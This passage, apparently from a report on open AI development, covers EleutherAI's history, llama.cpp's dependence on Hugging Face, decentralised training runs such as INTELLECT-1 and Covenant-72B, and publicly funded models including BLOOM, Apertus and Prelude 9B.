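After February 2022 the group went quiet. Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company. Wang and Gao joined OpenAI, and most members with text-to-image experience went to Stability AI. Others left for places with more activity, which made the server quieter still.

Pay was a large part of the problem. Phang and colleagues had found that volunteers often lost interest and delivered work late or not at all. In a retrospective, EleutherAI wrote that people won't do boring work they dislike unless someone pays them. Stella Biderman, who took over as leader, concluded that a group could hardly keep people if it taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to work for free.

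There was also less need for the group's largest models. EleutherAI had started training models because researchers could not get hold of one like GPT-3. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth place among the largest freely available language models, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. The group changed direction partly because that original need had been met. But Conjecture opened in March 2022, a month after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, so the group was losing its leaders before other open models overtook it.

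*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) came out of the new direction. The group trained eight models of different sizes on the Pile, and eight more of the same sizes on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, and the group published 154 snapshots of each model from different points in training. Researchers can therefore find out when a model learned something and what text it had been trained on by then. The models scored about as well as other open models of the same size.

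Biderman and colleagues ran three experiments to show what this made possible. When they repeated the last 7 percent and the last 21 percent of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, the models showed less gender bias in a test. They also found that a passage's place in the training order did not affect whether a model memorised it. Finally, from about 45 percent of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions about terms that were common in the data, while smaller models mostly did not.

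### EleutherAI as a non-profit

EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. It said that most contributors had been unable to sustain research alongside a forty-hour job, and that more than twenty of them were now doing research full time. Its first funders included Stability AI, CoreWeave, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the investor Nat Friedman, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*.

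EleutherAI's budget has stayed small. Herschander's February 2025 article *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reported that a venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status. Biderman refused. The sum was more than 30 times the annual budget, which was therefore below about $3.3 million, less than the cost of an hour of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. Grants came from the foundations Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, and from Hugging Face and Stability AI. Turning down investors has not made fundraising easy, because foundations still ask Biderman how they can be sure that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI". Companies that hire its staff have paid them three or four times what they earned at EleutherAI.

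The institute also receives grants of computing time. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman described working with Oak Ridge National Laboratory to train language models on two government supercomputers. Biderman called this an exception and said that no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion weights or more.

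In December 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. By its own count, it has produced more than 200 papers since 2020, and its models have been downloaded over 100 million times. In June 2025 it released the first version of the Common Pile, a training collection of openly licensed text. This addressed a weakness of the original Pile, which included more than 100 gigabytes of books from a private file-sharing site. EleutherAI also started a coalition with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh to improve the testing of AI models. Its safety researchers are looking for safeguards in open-weight models that still work after somebody retrains the model. Companies with closed models can partly avoid this problem by keeping the weights private.

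Volunteers still want to take part. EleutherAI organised a summer research programme in 2025 with no budget and expected about 100 applications. It received more than 500 and accepted 142 people, of whom 99 were still active at the end, according to EleutherAI. The programme produced at least four workshop papers, and most of the participants who worked on them had not published before. Because it lasted only a summer, it is weak evidence of whether people would stay for years.

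### llama.cpp and the cost of running a model

EleutherAI's volunteers trained models from scratch, while Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, worked on running models that had already been trained. In early 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model with code that needed an expensive Nvidia GPU. That March, Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs the model on an ordinary computer's processor and memory.

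Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, an August study of the project, explain why this works. To produce each token, a computer has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor, and it often spends more time moving them than calculating with them. The program therefore stores each weight with fewer bits, which is known as quantisation. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. If the computer reads every weight once for each token, its speed has a simple limit:

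tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the weights

A laptop whose memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second could produce at most 3 or 4 tokens a second with the larger file and about 14 with the smaller one. The smaller file stores the model less precisely, which sometimes lowers the model's quality.

By March 2026 llama.cpp ran on 17 kinds of hardware and supported 104 families of models. Popular desktop programs such as Ollama and LM Studio use it to run models, so many people depend on it without knowing it.

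Lee and colleagues examined all 7,681 changes that the project had accepted by then and worked out who had made them. People with no identified company or institution made about 65 percent of the changes in the first months and about 30 percent by 2026. Linux had shifted from volunteers to employees in much the same way, though part of the shift in llama.cpp came from Gerganov's core team, which had found money to work on it full time.

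Chip companies have a clear reason to help. Nvidia dominates data centres, but AMD, Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and Huawei can compete for AI that runs on laptops and phones if popular models work on their chips. The companies that make the models contribute much less. In a typical model family, the owner contributed nothing to the code that runs its model. Overall, owners made only 6.7 percent of model-related changes, compared with 34.4 percent by the core team and 30.2 percent by people whose employer is unknown. Each model needs little work, with a median of five changes compared with 40 for each kind of hardware. The core team and volunteers still do most of that work, although the companies that own the models could easily afford to do it.

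### Open at the edge, captured at the centre

Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, in June 2023 with money from Friedman, who also supported EleutherAI, and the investor Daniel Gross. The company had no clear business model. In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, and llama.cpp kept its licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code.

Hugging Face gains from free software that runs models because it is the main place where people look for models. It hosts public models for free and earns money from business customers. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes projects like llama.cpp open at the edge and captured at the centre. The edge is the user's own machine, where anyone can run a model without asking a cloud company. The centre is the work that has to happen first, such as adding support for a new model, converting its files into the right format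 and making them easy to find. Hugging Face now employs the people who do much of this work, and llama.cpp can download models directly from its site.

Their second example is Nvidia's work on Vulkan, an open standard that lets programs use graphics chips from any maker. llama.cpp supports Vulkan as an alternative to Nvidia's own software. Nvidia's share of the changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan code rose from almost nothing in 2024 to about half by 2026. One change added support for a feature that exists only on Nvidia's chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makers' chips could follow.

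Lee and colleagues don't accuse Hugging Face of closing anything, and their evidence shows dependence more clearly than harm. Anyone who disliked the company's decisions could copy the code and continue independently, but they would start without the people who understand the program best and review everyone else's changes. The difficulty of paying those people led ggml.ai to Hugging Face. The counts also have limits, since a small change can matter more than fifty large ones, and Lee and colleagues could not identify every contributor's employer.

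They propose three remedies. The US Federal Trade Commission could investigate how far users depend on one company's site and file format. Regulators could require the makers of large open models to supply working code for at least one kind of chip other than Nvidia's. Public research funders could pay for maintenance. Funding maintenance addresses the cause most directly, because ggml.ai needed money for salaries more than it needed regulation.

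SGLang, an open-source program, does a related job on a larger scale, running models on servers where many people use the same model at once. When several requests begin with the same text, it can reuse the work it has already done on that text, so a company can serve more customers with the same GPUs. Its developers founded a company, RadixArk, with $100 million of seed funding. Biderman had turned down the same sum because it would have meant giving up EleutherAI's charitable status. Investors can more easily see how to earn money from a program that cuts the cost of every request than from a set of models for studying how training works. RadixArk's investors will want a return, though, so SGLang may in time face the same questions about control as llama.cpp.

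### Who contributes to open language models

Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects to find out who takes part and when. They started from a list of 250 much-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Because the list missed some community-run projects, they added more through their own knowledge and contacts, and only six of the 17 interviewees came from the list. The projects included Meta's Llama and work by EleutherAI, research institutes in Singapore and Beijing, Norway's national library, and Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages. A sample like this can show how such projects work, but not how common each arrangement is.

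A small core team usually does the pretraining, while outsiders collect text in languages that the web covers poorly, write tests and improve shared software. Post-training is also mostly private. Hugging Face, for instance, showed unfinished versions of one model to a few start-ups and used their comments. But developers do share post-training data. The Beijing institute released one such collection, and within three months others had used it to train more than 130 models.

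Most outside contributions come after release, when people adapt a model to a language or a profession, report faults and publish research on it. The Indonesian company GoTo, for example, used Singapore's SEA-LION model to build a customer service assistant for its payments app. The original developers often have no direct contact with the people who build on their work.

Interviewees gave social, economic and technical motives. Many wanted to spread access to AI, share knowledge or make sure their own language was not left out, and some thought the public should be able to use what it had paid for. Companies wanted to attract customers, recruits and other developers to their products. Others cared about reproducible science, or wanted to show what small models could do. Interviewees also cited peer recognition and career development, which match Lerner and Tirole's reputation motive.

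Only a few organisations pretrain models, partly because of the compute required. EleutherAI's interviewee said that most organisations do not have enough. Some projects get it from public supercomputers, cloud companies' research credits or chipmakers. Expertise is also scarce. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, leaves training mostly to its internal team because its interviewee knew of few other people in Poland with the skills. Some companies keep their training methods secret. Developers also have to plan a run long in advance, and a partner who joins late can disrupt the experiments and the budget.

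### Why software, data and tests suit volunteers better

Volunteers can test a change to llama.cpp on a laptop, much as they can with Linux. GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's software for training models, is also free and open, but the project's interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that outside contributions are rare and come mostly from people who use the software in their work at universities or companies. Contributors need specialist knowledge, and code for training across many GPUs can only be properly tested on many GPUs. Whether volunteers can improve a program therefore depends a good deal on how expensive it is to test.

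Volunteers can also contribute data and tests fairly easily. A speaker of Javanese can check Javanese examples without knowing how to train a model. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, a program that runs the same tests on different models, credits 17 people for its 2021 version. Shared tests are valuable because small choices about how to score answers can change the results greatly. EleutherAI found that on one multiple-choice test, scoring the text of an answer instead of its letter raised scores by about as much as going from a model with 6.7 billion weights to one with 175 billion.

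This work also stays useful longer than a model does. GPT-NeoX-20B lost its place as the largest open model within a year, while the Evaluation Harness has become a standard tool. More than four years after the Pile's release, an interviewee from the Beijing institute named it as one of the institute's two main sources of training data.

Volunteers can sometimes avoid a training run by combining models that other people have already trained. In July 2021 OpenAI released image-generating models that it thought could produce only a limited range of pictures. Six days later an EleutherAI member had combined them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that judges how well a picture matches a caption, to generate pictures from written descriptions. This was possible only because OpenAI had released the weights of both. The results were worse than those of OpenAI's own text-to-image system, but the method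 saved tens of thousands of GPU-hours or more.

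## INTELLECT: training a model on scattered computers

Some researchers and start-ups want to spread a training run over many people's computers, as older science projects have done with other calculations. Folding@home uses volunteers' computers, connected over the internet, to simulate how proteins move, which helps drug research. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). An earlier project, SETI@home, searched for signs of extraterrestrial life on more than five million volunteers' computers, according to Gensyn's *GPT@home*.

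These projects could cut their work into nearly independent pieces. A home computer downloads a small job, works on it for hours and sends back a small result. If the owner switches the computer off, the project gives the job to someone else.

Developers can't split up ordinary pretraining this way. Each GPU processes a different batch of text and calculates how every weight should change. The GPUs must then combine their changes before starting the next batch. In a data centre they exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

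If a model has 10 billion weights and each change is a 32-bit number, one machine has to send 320 billion bits per step. This takes about 53 minutes over a connection that carries 100 million bits a second. In a real run, a machine with eight good GPUs took about 23 seconds to do the calculation for one step of a model that size, so over that connection it would spend less than 1 percent of its time training. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for a model with 671 billion weights and a typical home upload speed, and got 5,000 years.

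### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed letting each machine work alone for much longer. The method goes as follows:

1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each machine trains its copy for a set number of steps, perhaps 100, without contacting the others.
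3. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find out how far each weight has moved.
4. It compresses these differences and sends them to the other machines.
5. All the machines average the differences, apply the average to the old shared copy, and start again from the result.

In symbols, the last step is:

new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − each machine's weights)

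If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the machines' models. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

In the example above, sending 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones cuts the exchange from 3,200 seconds to 800. Exchanging once every 100 steps spreads those 800 seconds over about 38 minutes of calculation. Together, these changes cut the data sent by a factor of 400, and the machine spends roughly a quarter of its time waiting, down from more than 99 percent.

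DiLoCo loses some quality because the copies of the model drift apart while the machines work alone. Douillard and colleagues found that eight machines did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later measurements by Charles and colleagues, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), were less favourable. Epoch AI calculates from them that going from one machine to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the loss kept growing at that rate, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tested DiLoCo on anywhere near that many machines.

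### Prime Intellect's models

Prime Intellect, a start-up that rents out GPUs and sells training software, has built the best-known series of models associated with decentralised training, but it pretrained only the first on scattered machines.

| Model | Weights | Starting point | Where training happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (November 2024) | 10 billion | From scratch | Up to 14 machines on three continents |
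| INTELLECT-2 (May 2025) | 32 billion | QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | One cluster changed the weights, and scattered machines wrote practice answers |
| INTELLECT-3 (late 2025) | 106 billion | GLM-4.5-Air, from Z.ai | One cluster of 512 GPUs |

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day training run on a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, the same as EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B nearly three years earlier. It never used more than 112 Nvidia H100 GPUs at once, with eight in each machine.

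The machines lost about 4 percent of their time to exchanges when all of them were in the United States, 14 percent when some were in Europe and 17 percent when some were in Asia as well. When a new machine joined, the rest also stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. Once, four of twelve machines dropped out together and the team went back to a saved copy.

INTELLECT-1 performed respectably for its budget. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scored 37.5 percent. Two of Meta's first LLaMA models, trained on the same amount of text, scored 35.1 percent (7 billion weights) and 46.9 percent (13 billion). Both beat INTELLECT-1 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description. The models were trained on different text, so the scores don't show how much of the gap came from training on scattered computers. Prime Intellect released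 the weights, data and code, so INTELLECT-1 is fully open.

Thirty companies and individuals contributed the computing time, including Hugging Face, the start-up Arcee AI and many people known only by their usernames. The public could take part by renting H100s through Prime Intellect's platform for about $20 an hour, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*. If all 112 GPUs had run for all 42 days, they would have used about 113,000 GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the range that Denain and Wu assumed for a similar chip, that would cost between $170,000 and $340,000.

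For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect distributed only the part of the work that divides easily. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each problem, and different machines can write them without contacting each other. Outside machines answered mathematics and programming problems, while a cluster that the company trusted adjusted the weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). The cluster then sent out the new version, a 62-gigabyte file that took about 14 minutes to arrive.

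Meanwhile, the outside machines kept writing answers with an older version of the model, so almost no time was lost. In a trial with a much smaller model, answers from versions up to four steps old did no measurable harm. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI, and they did about four-fifths of the calculation.

The resulting model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model Prime Intellect started with. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 percent on one mathematics contest, from 64.8 to 64.9 on another, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test. It became slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B with a lot of reinforcement learning, which left little to gain.

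Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* describes two months of post-training and experiments on 512 H200 GPUs in one cluster, rather than on scattered computers. This is up to about 740,000 GPU-hours, more than six times as many as INTELLECT-1 could have used. Z.ai, another open-weight developer, had already paid for the pretraining, so the model's abilities come largely from Z.ai's work. Prime Intellect's next release, INTELLECT-3.1, is the same model with more reinforcement learning, according to FriendliAI's *INTELLECT 3.1*.

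### Covenant-72B and the cost of joining

The largest completed pretraining run of 2025 or 2026 that anyone could join appears to be Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI finished in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a model with 72 billion weights, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1.

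Covenant AI compressed the exchanges much more heavily. After every 30 steps, each machine divided its list of differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times fewer. The machine stored what it had left out and added most of it to the next exchange. The machines calculated for 20 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took about 70 seconds, or only 5.5 percent of their time.

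The model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU to Llama 2's 65.6, and 80.6 percent on HellaSwag to Llama 2's 84.3. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024 but that it is a bit old-fashioned now.

Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join. Each machine needs this much hardware because DiLoCo gives it a full copy of the model. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates that renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour and concludes that "almost no one can join". At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with no more than 20 at a time.

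Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, splits the model up instead, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. The machines have to communicate during every step, so the company compresses their messages 64-fold. In mid-2026 it trained a model with 100 billion weights on 48 older GPUs, rented for about $1.25 an hour each, in five American data centres. Training ran at about 65 percent of the speed it would have reached with the machines in one place.

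That was a test of the system, and Macrocosmos stopped it after two days to save money. The model had processed 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, and outsiders couldn't take part. Macrocosmos had opened a smaller run to the public in June 2025, but overload and deliberate attacks brought it down almost immediately. Another company, Pluralis, has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights by splitting it across volunteers' machines, according to Epoch AI.

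### How large a scattered run could get

A good consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, can perform about 8 × 10^13 operations a second. If training uses 30 percent of that, a run of 10^26 operations, the level that most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed under, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, takes:

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^13 × 0.3) ≈ 4.2 × 10^12 seconds ≈ 132,000 card-years

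Finishing in 100 days would take about 480,000 cards running continuously. SETI@home drew on ten times as many computers, but over many years, and few were comparable to a modern gaming machine. This estimate also ignores the quality lost when machines train separately. Epoch AI extrapolates a sixfold penalty for 10,000 machines, which would raise the total to about 800,000 card-years.

The table shows how long different networks would need for the same run at a constant speed.

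| Network | Operations per second | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that trained Covenant-72B, on average | about 7 × 10^16 | about 45 years |
| Covenant AI's network, as Epoch AI estimated it in December 2025 | 9 × 10^17 | 3.5 years |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10^18 | 16 months |
| One of the largest data centres of late 2025 | 3 × 10^20 | 4 days |

The first two rows give figures for the same network, but one is about 13 times the other. The lower figure follows from the run's published settings, with an average of 17 contributing machines each processing about 11.8 million tokens every 21 minutes. Epoch AI doesn't explain its higher figure, which may reflect the hardware's capacity rather than its actual use.

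Epoch AI is nonetheless fairly optimistic about the technology. It thinks engineers can combine several ways of reducing traffic, and bandwidth won't be the limit any time soon. It is less sure how much hardware people will contribute. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about as many as GPT-4 took. The ceiling may be much higher, since Bitcoin's network uses equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money would buy enough AI chips for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimates from these two comparisons that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

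The compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold at the frontier. At those rates, scattered projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI does not expect this before 2030. Between the latest large runs, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the scale grew eight-fold in 16 months, or a little under five-fold a year, which is no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, though such projects grow only when more people contribute expensive machines.

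### What contributors get

The contributors to INTELLECT-1 mainly got recognition. Prime Intellect showed the run's progress on a public dashboard and named the contributors in its report. This is close to the reputation motive that Lerner and Tirole described for programmers, but lending a GPU is a sign of wealth rather than skill, so it is unlikely to lead to a job.

Paying contributors attracts more machines but also people who cheat. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect recorded contributions on a test version of a shared public ledger, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. A contributor could save money by running a smaller model and passing off its answers as the required model's. To prevent this, each machine had to submit a kind of fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which a checker could verify up to 100 times faster than the machine had produced the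 answers. The system also chose the problems so that contributors couldn't pick easy ones, and it expelled machines that failed the checks.

Covenant AI used tokens, a tradable digital currency, issued by the Bittensor network. A checking program tested each machine's update on a little text and measured whether the model's predictions improved. If an update helped more on random text than on the machine's assigned text, the machine received a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work. On average, 24 machines submitted updates and 17 had them accepted. The surplus let the run replace a machine that dropped out, but about 30 percent of the work went unused.

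Running 24 machines at $50 an hour each for the roughly 80 days that the calculations took would cost about $2.3 million. Participants could recover this only if other people were willing to buy the tokens. The project therefore depended on the tokens' price and on whoever controlled their supply.

This became a problem within a month, when Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and Bittensor's token fell 15 percent (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling a supposedly decentralised network and of cutting off the tokens that were the team's income (Unchained, *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre, exits network as TAO falls 15%*). Steeves denied having the power to do so (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*).

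The remaining participants announced a run of about four weeks to train a model with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The run had probably not succeeded by the middle of the year, when Cruz still believed that the 100-billion-weight test was the largest of its kind.

Prime Intellect has also proposed giving people who supply compute, data or code an ownership share in the resulting models, according to Sacra's *Community-Owned AI Model Platform*. But a share in a model that anyone can download for free is worth little unless the owners can sell something that goes with it.

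### Prime Intellect's $130 million

In 2026 Prime Intellect raised $130 million in a round led by Radical Ventures that included the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell. Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* reports annualised revenue of more than $100 million and more than 6,000 customers, who rent GPUs and pay for tools to train and run their own models. One customer, the finance company Ramp, trained a model with 35 billion weights that beat Anthropic's Claude Opus at finding answers in spreadsheets.

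The announcement does not mention volunteers or scattered machines, and the company's plans include "ever-larger compute clusters". The company still releases models and training software, which now complement the services it sells, much as Linux complemented IBM's. Nvidia benefits as an investor, a customer and the maker of the chips used for training.

This is ordinary venture funding, and the company had relied on it before. It has raised over $150 million in total, so about $20 million came from earlier rounds. Even for INTELLECT-1, a company's paid staff wrote most of the software, and a community supplied the GPUs. The GPU time for that run was worth at most about 0.25% of the new investment.

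## BLOOM, Apertus and OpenEuroLLM: models trained on public supercomputers

Many governments own supercomputers and give researchers free time on them. The GPUs are in one place, with fast connections, so developers avoid the slow exchanges between GPUs that INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B had to work around. Three public projects have used such machines to train language models from scratch: BLOOM in France in 2022, Apertus in Switzerland in 2025 and the EU's Prelude 9B in 2026. The largest run, for Apertus, used about 14 times as many operations as training Covenant-72B.

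### BigScience and BLOOM

BLOOM was created by BigScience, a research workshop that began when GENCI, the public body that owns France's Jean Zay supercomputer, granted it time on the machine. Hugging Face and French language-technology researchers founded the workshop and soon opened it to people elsewhere. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds of them worked directly on something the project released.

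Members split into 30 working groups and could join several. Each group had chairs who organised one part of the project. Linguists, lawyers and philosophers took part as well as programmers. The paper credits about 110 people with the dataset and 28 with the engineering. The dataset contained 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

The training run used 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs for about three and a half months, or 1.08 million GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the range that Denain and Wu assumed for a newer chip, this computing time would have cost $1.6 million to $3.2 million. The project's total use of Jean Zay was larger. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run caused about 37 percent of the project's carbon emissions from computing, and that trial runs, testing and other work caused the rest.

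BLOOM has 176 billion weights, one billion more than GPT-3. Its developers lacked the computing time to test design choices at that size, so they tested them on models with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion weights and acknowledged that the results might not hold at full size. While BLOOM was training, other researchers published evidence that large models need much more text for their size than developers had been giving them. BLOOM's developers responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text to the 341 billion they had collected. This gave BLOOM about two tokens per weight, compared with more than 200 for Apertus.

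BLOOM's closest rival was OPT-175B, an English model of the same size from Meta. When each model was given one worked example, BLOOM beat OPT on four of seven English tests and matched it on the other three. Without an example, BLOOM generally scored lower. But on most of these tests the models' average scores were close to what guessing would give, so the comparison mainly shows that training on many languages had not obviously harmed BLOOM's English.

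BLOOM scored 34 to 35 on a standard measure of similarity to human translations when translating between English and French, while M2M-100, a model built only for translation, scored 40 to 44. On a different set of sentences, BLOOM was better than M2M-100 at translating Swahili into English (37.4 against 30.4) but worse at translating English into Swahili (20.5 against 26.9), and neither model could translate English into Yoruba.

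BigScience disbanded after releasing BLOOM, because its only goal had been to release a large language model and its grant paid for computer time rather than permanent staff. Its other work included the dataset, a public log of every problem during training, a collection of test questions in many wordings, and software that added these questions to EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness. BigScience also wrote a licence with 13 restrictions on harmful uses, so BLOOM would fail the OSI's later requirement that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

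The model itself became outdated much faster. In 2025 the Apertus team named BLOOM as one of the few earlier models trained on many languages, but did not include it among the more than twenty models it tested Apertus against. BLOOM was also expensive to run. Le Scao and colleagues measured its emissions on a rented machine with 16 GPUs. At the prices used above, running one copy on that machine would cost roughly $210,000 to $420,000 a year, more than a tenth of the cost of training the model.

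### Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists just over 100 people: three leaders, a core team of 17 from the two universities, about 70 other contributors and 12 advisers, two of whom work at a law firm.

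The team trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 GPUs of Alps, the centre's supercomputer. The run took 6.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifteenth of 10^26, and about 6 million GPU-hours. At the same assumed prices, those GPU-hours would cost $9 million to $18 million. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS has committed more than 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and related research, and the ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, also provides money.

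The developers followed stricter data rules than most. They used only openly available text and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to older copies of the web too, including copies made before a site had opted out. They also filtered out personal information, toxic text and material without a permissive licence.

To stop the models learning to recite their training text word for word, the Apertus team left out some tokens when scoring their predictions. They checked this by planting passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. The models recalled these passages no better than ones they had never been trained on. The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 test passages, all from often-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The method chooses which tokens to leave out based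 on the 50 tokens before them, so slightly different copies of a text can have different tokens left out, and the models can still learn all of it.

Apertus is weaker than open-weight models of similar size. The table gives scores, in percent, for post-trained versions. OLMo 2 is an earlier fully open model from Ai2 with fewer than half as many weights as Apertus.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) |
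|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge, English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Academic knowledge, 15 languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

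Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute the weakness in mathematics and programming to post-training, since most of the other models had been through a kind of reinforcement learning that Apertus had not. This can't be the whole explanation, because Apertus already trailed after pretraining, when it scored 65.2 percent on MMLU, compared with 75.9 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. The data rules may account for some of the gap. But a much smaller OLMo 2 model, whose training data is also public, scored higher on MMLU than Apertus, so using public data does not explain the whole gap.

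Apertus beat Llama at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, in all six of its written forms. In October 2026 the organisation that represents Romansh speakers reported clear progress since then and credited its own translation system with helping, according to *Lia Rumantscha* in the Swiss trade magazine Persönlich.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), published by the broadcaster Swissinfo, reports more than four million downloads of Apertus. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and over 100 models derived from it. The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of administrative documents to Apertus, and the migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most.

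The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a service that answers questions about the city and found that it was still worse than commercial models at limiting its answers to what the sources support. Liip has not used it for clients. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

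The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 and plans version 2.0 for 2027. Version 1.5 can interpret images and reasons better than its predecessor. According to an interview published by the consultancy ti&m, the team plans two releases a year. Each release needs more time on Alps, and Lavrovsky acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about how much of the country's public compute Apertus should have.

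### OpenEuroLLM and Prelude 9B

OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 European universities, companies and supercomputing centres with a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory owned by the chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. The EU's Digital Europe Programme provides part of the money. The full budget would have paid for less than half a day of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

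The consortium started work in early 2025 and announced its first official model, Prelude 9B, on December 2, 2026. The developers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 GPUs on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than for Covenant-72B.

| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B | Prelude 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
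| Supercomputer | Jean Zay, France | Alps, Switzerland | Leonardo, Italy |
| GPUs | 384 | 2,048 to 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Weights | 176 billion | 70 billion | 9 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion | about 10 trillion |
| Operations | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^23 |

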